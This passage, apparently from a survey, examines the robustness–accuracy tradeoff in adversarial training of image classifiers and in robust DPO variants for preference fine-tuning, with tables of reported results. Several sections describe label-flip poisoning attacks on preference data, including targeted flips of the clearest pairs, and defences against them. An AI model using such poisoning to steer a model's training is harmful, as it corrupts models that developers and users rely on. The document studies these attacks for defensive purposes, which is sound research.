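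The adversary changes each pixel value of the picture $x$ by at most ε to produce $x'$, and the label $y$ stays the same. This is close to the Wasserstein hedge, except that each picture has its own budget instead of all pictures sharing one. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after the adversary alters them.

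Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers usually start from a small random change to the picture, take about ten steps that each raise the loss, and bring any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. They then update the network on the altered picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that each training step then takes about nine times as much compute.

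### Clean and robust accuracy since 2018

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the usual ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) give typical early figures in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*. Ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% robust accuracy. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points, to 87.3%, and raised robust accuracy by 42.3 points, to 45.8%.

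Adversarial training barely reduced clean accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) report 99.50% clean accuracy for an ordinary network and 99.36% for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network also had 96% robust accuracy against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

In the latest comparison, *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) took the 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard and looked up the accuracy of ordinary models on the same images.

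| Dataset and ε | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, robust | Best ordinary model, clean | Average gap to an ordinary model of similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The gap to the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because some of the best ordinary models were first trained on enormous outside collections of pictures. The last column is fairer, but it averages over old and new methods, and for about half of the models Bunzel used the figure for a related design because nobody had published one for the exact design. Clean accuracy has clearly improved since 2018, but it still falls well short of what ordinary training achieves,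 especially when there are many classes.

### A conflict built into the data

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that adversarially trained classifiers lose accuracy because the features that make a classifier accurate may be the same ones an adversary can change. The argument uses an invented example with two classes, called cats ($y=+1$) and dogs ($y=-1$) here.

 

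One reliable feature equals the class label $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches $y$ only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches $y$ 99.87% of the time.

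An adversary that can shift every feature by up to ε = 0.06 is far too weak to flip the reliable feature, which is always 1 or −1. But it can move the average of a cat's weak features from about 0.03 to about −0.03, which drops the accuracy of a classifier that relies on the average to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95% accurate with or without the adversary. Switching to it lowers accuracy by 4.9 points when there is no adversary and raises it by almost 95 points when there is one.

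No classifier can combine near-perfect clean accuracy with high robust accuracy on this data. Consider inputs whose reliable feature indicates a cat and whose weak features indicate a dog. In clean data, these inputs are the 5% of dogs whose reliable feature is misleading. Under attack, 95% of cats look the same. The classifier must give these dogs and cats the same label, and Tsipras and colleagues prove that if its clean error is $e$, its robust accuracy is at most $\frac{0.95}{0.05}e = 19e$. With 99% clean accuracy it can reach at most 19% robust accuracy, and with 96% at most 76%. More data would not help, since the limit applies even to a classifier built from the exact distribution.

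It is less clear that real pictures are like this. Researchers choose ε small enough that people will not notice the changes, so a person should be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small test in which people classified pictures that had fooled their best model. They estimate that people would also level off at around 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, because about one in ten no longer looks like its label. So there seems to be some conflict between accuracy and robustness at 8/255, but not enough to explain why the best robust accuracy is still 75%.

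Recent theory suggests that this kind of conflict can be real but small. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, outside one special case, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data, though that amount may depend on ε. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, bound how far adversarial training can move the boundary between two classes when the classifier can take any shape. The distance is at most proportional to ε if the best boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners.

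Near the best boundary the two labels are almost equally likely, so moving the boundary slightly causes few extra errors. The lost accuracy should therefore grow roughly with the square of the distance moved, which gives $\varepsilon^2$ for a smooth boundary. The loss is also quadratic in the control problems. But the finite-data version of the theorem needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ samples. A CIFAR-10 picture has $d = 3{,}072$ pixel values, so at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ the required number of samples has nearly 7,000 digits.

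### Too little data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) described a simple problem in which one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy takes many more. Each picture has $d$ pixels, and each pixel carries a signal of about 1, whose sign depends on the class, plus noise of size $\sigma \approx d^{1/4}$. A simple classifier averages $n$ labeled pictures, after flipping the sign of those from the second class, and uses the average as its weights.

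Each weight is then a signal of about 1 plus noise of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. On an ordinary picture, the noise in the weights mostly cancels across pixels. An adversary can prevent this by shifting each pixel against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. When noise dominates the weights, the drop is about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$, compared with a signal of about $d$. The signal is larger only if $n$ exceeds roughly $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, or $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. However, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) shows for a similar problem that most of the additional examples can be unlabeled.

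This explains low robust accuracy, but not why clean accuracy falls. To explain that drop, Raghunathan and colleagues built an example in which the true function is a staircase. Nearly all data points lie at whole numbers, in the middle of the steps, and the adversary can move a point slightly to either side without changing the right answer. With few samples, ordinary training fits a straight line through the middles of the steps, which is almost perfect on typical points. Adversarial training has to make the function flat around every training point. With 40 samples, it produces a staircase with steps in the wrong places, but with 25,000 it finds the true staircase and beats ordinary training. If the true function is flat everywhere, adversarial training does better at every sample size.

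The CIFAR-10 results fit this account fairly well. The adversarially trained network classified every training image correctly, even under attack, so it was large enough for the task, but it did worse on new images. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew.

Tsipras and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training helped when data were scarce, most visibly on MNIST, and hurt when data were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the difference on MNIST to their networks' better starting point, but this does not resolve the difference on CIFAR-10. A 2020 theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues may reconcile these results. In their analysis, the gap first widens and then closes as data accumulate, provided the adversary is weak.

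Unlabeled pictures give a more direct test. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), an ordinary classifier labels 500,000 extra pictures, and a second network then trains adversarially on both the original and the extra pictures. The extra pictures raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training with the same extra pictures reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so the gap between ordinary and adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. When the adversary rotated and shifted pictures instead of altering pixels, adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% even without extra data, probably because rotated and shifted pictures are useful training examples.

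Even where more data could fix the loss of accuracy, training may take too much computation to be practical. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images to reach 74% robust accuracy. They estimate that, even with unlimited images, matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top chips of 2024.

### Well-separated classes and imperfect training

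Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, attribute the lost accuracy to the training methods. They found that any two CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in at least one pixel value, about seven times the usual ε. For MNIST the minimum difference was 0.737, against an ε of 0.1. After they removed three bad examples, street-view house numbers had the narrowest separation, at 0.094 against an ε of 0.031.

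If pictures from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives each picture the label of the nearest class classifies perfectly, even when an adversary moves a picture by less than $r$. The moved picture is still closer to its own class than to any other, so its label stays the same. Yang and colleagues point out that the cats and dogs in the Tsipras example are not separated this way, because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features overlap.

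The proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from 50,000 pictures. A new picture of a cat may be far from every training picture of a dog and still be closer to one of them than to any training picture of a cat. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that an altered picture can stop looking like its label without coming close to any other picture in the dataset, and separation between the pictures doesn't rule this out.

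Yang and colleagues' experiments show room for better training. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network scored 99.8% on training pictures and 83.5% on new ones, while an ordinarily trained network scored 93.8% on new ones. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. On the house numbers, with one robust training method, this raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The improvements on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and with plain adversarial training robust accuracy fell slightly. More recently, *Robust Alignment* (2026) reported that a modified form of adversarial training improved both clean and robust accuracy on three datasets. Some of the accuracy loss therefore comes from the training method. But too little data would also be expected to produce a large gap between training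 and test accuracy, so these experiments don't separate the two explanations very well.

### TRADES and an explicit price dial

Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of pictures that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that the adversary can push them across. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the training objective:

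$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \frac1\lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct labels. The second penalizes any difference between the outputs for the original and the altered picture, whether or not the label is right, so it also works on unlabeled pictures. A lower λ means more caution, as with the multiplier in risk-sensitive control.

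Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 at several settings. The errors below follow from the accuracies they report. The last column gives the share of pictures that would have to be under attack for a setting to have the same overall accuracy as the one in the row above.

| 1/λ | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error | Break-even share under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
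| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% | – |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% | 19% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 51.8% | 34% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% | 59% |

As the setting increases from 0.1 to 1, robust accuracy rises by about four points for each point of clean accuracy lost. From 2 to 5, it rises by only 0.7 points for each point lost. The boundary error keeps falling, but a growing share of the drop comes from pictures that the classifier now gets wrong without any attack. On MNIST, increasing the setting from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

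### Estimation price and conflict price

The three explanations are not exclusive, and for preference fine-tuning the useful distinction is whether the loss would remain if data were unlimited. Let $\hat\theta_0$ and $\hat\theta_\rho$ be the unhedged and hedged models that a developer actually trains. Let $\theta_0^*$ and $\theta_\rho^*$ be the ones they would get with unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training. With quality $Q$ measured on the nominal distribution,

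$$\text{price} = \underbrace{Q(\theta_0^*)-Q(\theta_\rho^*)}_{\text{conflict}} + \underbrace{\big[Q(\theta_\rho^*)-Q(\hat\theta_\rho)\big]-\big[Q(\theta_0^*)-Q(\hat\theta_0)\big]}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

The conflict price is never negative, for the same reason as in the egg example. The estimation price is the extra quality the hedged model loses to limited data and imperfect training. It can be negative if the hedge prevents overfitting, as with the rotated pictures. Any true negative price, including those Jian and Yang reported for preference data, must therefore come from estimation.

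A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so one classifier can in principle label both versions correctly. Some preference shifts also leave the right answer unchanged, such as rewording "How long should I boil an egg?" as "egg boil how long". Any accuracy lost by making a model robust to rewording should therefore come mostly from estimation error due to limited data. More prompts, including unlabeled ones, may reduce that loss.

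Suppose 80% of users want the short egg answer, 20% want the long one, and nothing in the prompt tells them apart. A model that always gives the short answer satisfies 80% of users but none of the minority. The best it can do for the worse-off group is to choose between the answers at random with equal probability, which satisfies half of each group. Overall satisfaction then falls from 80% to 50%, and training on more comparisons would not change that. The same problem arises in training models to refuse, when a harmful request looks just like a harmless one.

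The separation argument does not apply to raw preference data either. Pictures with different labels were always some distance apart, but in the egg data the same prompt and the same two responses appear with both verdicts, so the distance is zero. Majority verdicts may be better separated, except where opinion is close to evenly split. Since labelers often disagree, each comparison gives less information about the majority view than a picture's label gives about its class, so the accuracy lost to estimation error may well be larger for preferences than for pictures.

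Developers can investigate whether estimation or conflict is responsible by training hedged and unhedged models on growing shares of their data, as Raghunathan and colleagues did with CIFAR-10. If the gap in nominal quality keeps shrinking, much of it is probably due to estimation. If the gap levels off above zero, conflict is the more likely cause, although a small network or a poor training method could produce the same curve. Tsipras and colleagues found opposite trends, which is a reason not to extrapolate far from a few points.

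## Hedging against wrong or changed preference labels

A developer can trust the recorded prompts and responses and doubt only which response people prefer. This is the narrowest hedge on a preference dataset and the easiest to compute, because each preference label has only two possible values.

If a share $p$ of people prefers response A to response B, and $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ is the DPO loss at margin $m$, the average loss on the pair is

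$$p\,\ell(m) + (1-p)\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + (1-p)\,m,$$

because $\ell(-m)$ always exceeds $\ell(m)$ by exactly $m$. The average is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$, so altering the labels amounts to giving the model a different probability to aim for. Take a pair on which 70 labelers in 100 chose A. Plain DPO aims for 70%, a margin of 0.85. As in the egg example, misclicks among the 30 votes for B call for a higher target, and a drift of users towards B calls for a lower one.

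### Correcting mistaken labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each recorded verdict reverses the true preference with a known probability ε, below one half. Their method, rDPO, uses the loss

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. The extra term rewards confidence. With ε = 0.1, the model's target on the example pair is 75%, the true share that would produce a recorded 70%. Conservative DPO, an older heuristic, smooths the labels instead. Its loss is $\ell(m) + \varepsilon m$, which lowers the target from 70% to 66%.

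The correction needs more data than training on clean labels. For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. At a flip rate of 0.4, the same guarantee takes 25 times as many comparisons as with clean labels. The correction also depends on the assumed flip rate. If the 30 labelers who chose B actually preferred it, the 75% target is too high, and an assumed rate of 0.3 would raise it to 100%. *ROPO* (2024) argues that neither rDPO nor conservative DPO is noise-tolerant in most cases, that is, neither would generally produce the same model from noisy labels as from clean ones.

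*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposed Dr. DPO, which doesn't require knowing how often labels are flipped. It weights each comparison by $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, so comparisons that the model already fits count for more. In the paper's toy example, one comparison has a loss of 0.1 and another, whose label is flipped, has a loss of 1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the first gets almost all the weight.

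The formula selects the nearby distribution on which the model does best, although Wu and colleagues derive it from distributionally robust optimization and call the weights a worst case. That suits mislabeled data but does not protect a minority. At the default β′ = 1, training maximizes the average probability the model assigns to the recorded verdicts. For the example pair, this average is $0.3 + 0.4\,\sigma(m)$, which keeps rising as the margin m goes to infinity, so the 30 votes for B end up with no influence.

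Wu and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia-2.8B, using Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They randomly reversed up to 40% of the training labels. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model ranks as the labelers did, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 rated the model's response above the dataset's preferred one.

| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
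|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Conservative DPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Without added label flips, Dr. DPO improves both measures, while rDPO improves accuracy but loses 2.2 points of win rate. Wu and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the original labels already contain mistakes. This is plausible, but two of the four methods won more often after training on corrupted labels than on the originals, so the win rates probably vary a lot between runs. On Jian and Yang's emotion benchmark with no shift, Dr. DPO lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on one small model and 4.6 on another.

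Newer methods try to find the individual mistakes. *PLC-DPO* (2026) allows for correct pairs, reversed pairs and pairs that carry no preference. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) defends against attackers who choose which labels to flip to steer the model towards a policy of their own. It removes or downweights the pairs that most influence training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison its own weight, which can fall far enough to reverse the label. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped, its model's win rate did not drop as the flips increased, and the model beat plain DPO trained on clean labels.

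Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on this approach. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response in a pair, and the label is as likely to be flipped as not. Someone who knew the true preference exactly would still be wrong 30% of the time about whether such a label was flipped, because a vote for the less popular response could be a flip or an honest minority opinion. Finding every flip among $n$ comparisons with one vote each requires true margins of around $\log n$. For 60,000 comparisons that is a margin of 11, or odds of 60,000 to 1, and few human preferences are that lopsided.

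### DPO-PRO and the worst case for each pair

DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, assumes no particular kind of error. It starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer A, and an adversary may replace $q$ with any $p$ within a chi-squared distance ρ:

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho.$$

The average loss $\ell(m) + (1-p)m$ is a straight line in $p$. If the model leans towards A, so that $m$ is positive, the adversary does the most damage by making $p$ as small as the budget allows. If the model leans towards B, the adversary makes $p$ as large as possible. The worst-case probability is therefore

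$$\hat p = \begin{cases} q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)} & \text{if the model leans towards A},\\ q + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)} & \text{if it leans towards B},\end{cases}$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Putting $\hat p$ back into the loss gives, wherever the cutoff doesn't apply,

$$\text{robust loss} = \text{DPO loss} + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|.$$

The hedge therefore penalizes the size of the margin, most heavily where opinion is evenly split. With ρ = 0.04, the penalty per unit of margin is 0.1 for an even split, 0.06 when 90% agree, 0.02 when 99% agree, and zero when everyone agrees.

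For the example pair, $q = 0.7$ and the adversary can move the probability by $\sqrt{0.04\times0.21}\approx 0.092$, so the training target drops to 0.608. The model's margin falls from 0.85 to 0.44. If the preference really is 70%, the loss rises by 0.018, from 0.611 to 0.629. If it has dropped to 60.8%, the hedge lowers the loss from 0.689 to 0.669, a difference of 0.019 before rounding.

Both figures are close to ρ/2. For a small shift in the target, the loss rises by about the square of the shift divided by $2q(1-q)$, and the chi-squared budget makes that ratio equal to ρ/2. Doubling the shift to 18 points requires a radius of 0.16 and makes the increase in loss almost four times as large, at 0.070.

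The penalty also has a corner at zero margin, which completely erases weak preferences. At ρ = 0.04, the best margin is zero for every pair on which fewer than about 60% of people agree, so the model treats these pairs as ties. At ρ = 0.1, the threshold rises to 65%.

DPO-PRO requires an estimate of how strong each preference is. A single vote gives $q = 1$, which the adversary cannot change, so the loss reduces to that of plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging several votes, asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly, or converting reward model scores into probabilities. A developer who has only single votes can set $q$ slightly below 1, but the penalty is then the same for every pair.

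### DPO-PRO with switched labels

For the main test, Kim and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and treated the preferences of a strong reward model as the truth. They blended each true probability $q^*$ with its reverse to get the training label $(1-\alpha)q^* + \alpha(1-q^*)$, and trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, at three levels of $\alpha$. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the model's response beat the dataset's preferred one, as judged by GPT-4o-mini and by a reward model.

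| Method | Judge, α = 0 | Judge, α = 0.3 | Judge, α = 0.6 | Reward model, α = 0 | Reward model, α = 0.3 | Reward model, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

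With clean labels, the judge's verdicts imply that DPO-PRO scores 0.5, 2.1 and 3.4 points below plain DPO for the three radii. By the reward model's scores, DPO-PRO beats plain DPO at the two smaller radii and loses only at the largest. At a noise level of α = 0.3, every version of DPO-PRO does worse than plain DPO on both measures. The text of *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* describes DPO-PRO as ahead at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but the paper's table contradicts this. A later version of the work, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), also by Kim, Verma and colleagues, acknowledges the loss at 0.3.

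The loss at α = 0.3 follows from the formulas. Blending turns a true preference probability of 90% into 66%, which weakens the preference but keeps its direction. The margin should be enlarged to correct for this, as rDPO does, but DPO-PRO shrinks it further. At α = 0.6, a true 90% becomes 42%, so the training labels favour the worse response. A model that learns less from these labels does better, and DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.1 should learn almost nothing, because every blended probability lies between 40% and 60%. The gains of 0.3 to 2.3 points at this level are therefore weak evidence about protection against realistic noise.

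The Dr. DPO rows also need some caution. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues write the Dr. DPO loss with the opposite sign, which puts more weight on badly fitted comparisons instead of less. If their experiments also used that sign, those rows describe a different method.

### DPO-PRO in a public health program

The other test involves ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can personally call only some of the mothers each week, 210 of 2,100 in the simulation. The language model turns an instruction such as "Prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries" into a formula that scores each mother, and a planning algorithm then selects whom to call. Kim and colleagues built 9,500 comparisons from 190 instructions. To estimate how strong each preference was, they asked GPT-4o-mini ten times which formula had led to the better outcome.

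The first runs used Llama 3 8B with ρ = 0.1. With no added noise, plain DPO had a win rate of 55.0%, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%, almost 20 points below plain DPO. With noise added at α = 0.3, plain DPO fell to 45.0% while DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. It is hard to see why corrupted labels would nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, and large variation between runs seems as likely an explanation as robustness.

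The later version used Phi-3-mini, four radii, and an additional measure based on human-designed scoring formulas. On that measure, all four versions of DPO-PRO beat both baselines. With no added noise, the average reward was 5,465 for plain DPO and 5,797 for DPO-PRO at ρ = 0.3, an improvement of 6%. With noise added at α = 0.3, the averages were 5,707 and 5,905. The judge's win rates were less clear. Without added noise, they ranged from 13.5% to 17.7% for DPO-PRO, compared with 15.4% for plain DPO. Plain DPO again earned more reward with corrupted labels than without. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original labels were already very noisy, and that the added noise kept the model from overfitting to them. If so, this task has no true zero-noise condition, so its results don't measure the price of robustness under correct labels.

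When told to prefer young and elderly mothers, the plain DPO model wrote a formula that also gave extra points for low education and low income. The hedged model, DPO-PRO, dropped the points for income but kept those for education. When told to prioritize midday calls, the DPO model put the most weight on the 10:30 to 12:30 slot, while DPO-PRO selected only the early afternoon.

### TPO and single votes

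Most preference datasets have one vote per comparison, which leaves DPO-PRO nothing to hedge. The label-level part of TPO, Jian and Yang's method, covers this case by using a Wasserstein distance in which flipping a label costs one unit. The adversary can then turn a recorded vote for A into a vote for B with probability up to ρ, even though the data contain no votes for B. If the model agrees with the recorded vote, the adversary uses the full budget. If it disagrees, a flip would only lower the loss, so the adversary leaves the label alone. The worst-case loss is

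$$\ell(m) + \rho\,\max(m, 0).$$

For positive margins the slope is $\rho - \sigma(-m)$, which is zero when the modeled probability of B equals ρ. The best margin is therefore

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

for ρ below one half, and zero from there on. It is about 2.9 at ρ = 0.05 and 1.39 at ρ = 0.2. The loss is the same as that of conservative DPO whenever the model agrees with the label, so a worst-case hedge and an old heuristic for noisy data lead to the same target.

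If everyone really does prefer A, as the vote indicated, the hedged model's loss is $-\log(1-\rho)$, while the unhedged loss can get as close to zero as training allows. Hedging therefore adds about 0.010 to the loss at ρ = 0.01, 0.051 at 0.05 and 0.105 at 0.1. This increase is roughly proportional to ρ, whereas in the 70% example it grew with the square of the shift in probability. The difference arises because the target probability is now 1, the edge of the possible range. The loss curve still slopes there, so a small step back raises the loss in proportion to the size of the step, much as in a linear program whose solution sits at a corner.

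This calculation overstates the price of robustness in practice. Real training stops at a finite margin, and if that margin is below 2.9, a radius of 0.05 changes little. Disagreement among labelers also restores the flat bottom. If 70 votes for A and 30 for B enter the data as separate examples, the target for A under TPO with ρ = 0.05 is $0.7\times0.95 = 66.5\%$, and the price is only 0.003.

For the example pair, the losses compare as follows:

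| Loss | Probability the model aims for | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% | no limit |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 75% | 1.10 |
| Plain DPO | 70% | 0.85 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 66% | 0.66 |
| TPO label hedge, ρ = 0.1 | 63% | 0.53 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.04 | 61% | 0.44 |

For their poisoning tests, Jian and Yang switched off TPO's prompt and group parts and trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on the emotion data. They reversed labels at random in one attack and, in the other, on the pairs with the clearest preferences according to a reward model.

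Every method lost accuracy as the share of reversed labels grew. rDPO did best under random flips, as its derivation would suggest. TPO mostly beat plain DPO there and roughly matched Dr. DPO. When the attack targeted the clearest pairs, Dr. DPO was strong at low poisoning rates, and TPO beat all the other methods at higher rates. Jian and Yang think the limit on large margins may explain this, since it also limits how confidently the model can learn a reversed label.

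Jian and Yang tried only flip rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 for rDPO, even when they had reversed 40% of the labels, so rDPO might have done better with a wider search. They also chose every method's settings using clean validation data, which a developer with a poisoned dataset may not have.

All the poisoning tests flip some labels, but the main benchmark has a condition without flips. In that condition, the label hedge alone lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 85.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and raised it from 88.8% to about 89.8% on LLaMA-3.2-1B. Jian and Yang also trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on UltraFeedback with the other two hedges switched on. The average score on six general benchmarks was 28.6 with a label radius of 0, 28.8 with 0.01 and 28.6 with 0.05. Instruction-following scores rose by about two points, and scores on hard mathematics fell by about one point.

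### Hedging without a single reward

DPO-PRO and TPO both adjust a DPO margin, so they keep the Bradley–Terry assumption that each response has a single score. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (October 2026) drops this assumption and uses a table of probabilities $P(i \succ j)$, one for each pair of responses to a prompt. The preferences in this table can include cycles.

With no single score to maximize, the aim is a policy that is hard to beat. The policy π faces an opponent ν, which is another policy, and an adversary who may alter the table. Leaving out the KL penalties on both policies, the problem is

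$$\max_\pi\;\min_\nu\;\min_{P\in\,\mathcal U_\rho}\; P(\pi \succ \nu).$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\nu)$ is the probability that people prefer a response from π to one from ν. The set $\mathcal U_\rho$ contains every preference table whose KL divergences from the estimated table sum to at most ρ over all pairs. This limit applies to the table as a whole, so the adversary will concentrate its changes where they do the most harm. Changing a 52–48 preference to an even split adds 0.0008 to the sum, while doing the same to an 80–20 preference adds 0.22. A policy that relies on many narrow wins is therefore very vulnerable.

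The shared budget makes the exact problem intractable in general, so the paper solves an approximation with four players. The fourth player sets the adversary's penalty for departing from the estimated table. The paper proves that the solution is close to optimal when the list of responses is short and fixed.

The first experiment used 60 artificial prompts with three responses each. The preferences formed a cycle with one narrow win, between 51.5% and 54%, and two wide ones. When the training radius matched the test radius, the hedged policy had a better worst case than the unhedged one on all 60 prompts, and it closed 91% to 97% of the gap to the best possible policy. But if the real shift is smaller than the one the hedge was built for, the hedged policy can do worse than the unhedged one even in the worst case. A policy trained with a radius of 0.4 did worse on average than the unhedged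 policy when the adversary had a budget of only 0.05 or 0.1, and at 0.05 it was worse on every prompt.

In a second experiment, three simulated groups of annotators judged continuations of film reviews. One group liked detail, one liked brevity and one liked balance. The nominal preferences gave the groups equal weight, and the test used 600 other mixtures drawn at random. Depending on the radii, the hedged policy was more popular than the unhedged one under 77% to 99% of the mixtures. The smallest training radius worked best, even for mixtures far from the nominal one. The percentage was also highest for mixtures near the nominal one, where hedging should help least. Without KL penalties, no policy can beat the unhedged optimum under the nominal preferences, so part of this advantage must come from the penalties or from imperfect training.

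The last experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts. A small ranking model supplied the training preferences, and three larger language models not used in training judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. Across the six combinations of judge and training radius, the hedged model won 57.7% to 73.2% of comparisons with the unhedged model in five and tied in the sixth. This preference shift is more realistic than switching labels because it comes from a real change of judge.

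### Is it enough to doubt the labels?

Kim and colleagues argue that hedging against changes to the whole dataset is needlessly conservative. An adversary who controls prompts and responses as well as labels can shift weight to very unlikely prompts, and training for those prompts makes the model worse on ordinary requests. Developers control how they collect prompts and responses, and uncertainty about these shrinks as the data grow. Human preferences stay uncertain however many comparisons a developer collects, so Kim and colleagues would hedge only against uncertainty in the preferences.

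The computational side of this argument is convincing. DPO-PRO has an exact formula and adds almost nothing to training time, whereas hedges on the whole dataset usually rely on approximations. There is also some evidence that label hedges lose less performance. On Jian and Yang's Qwen model, TPO's label hedge lost 1.2 points without a shift, compared with 2.0 for the Wasserstein hedge on the whole dataset. Kim and colleagues' experiments don't test the claim, because their only robust baseline was Dr. DPO.

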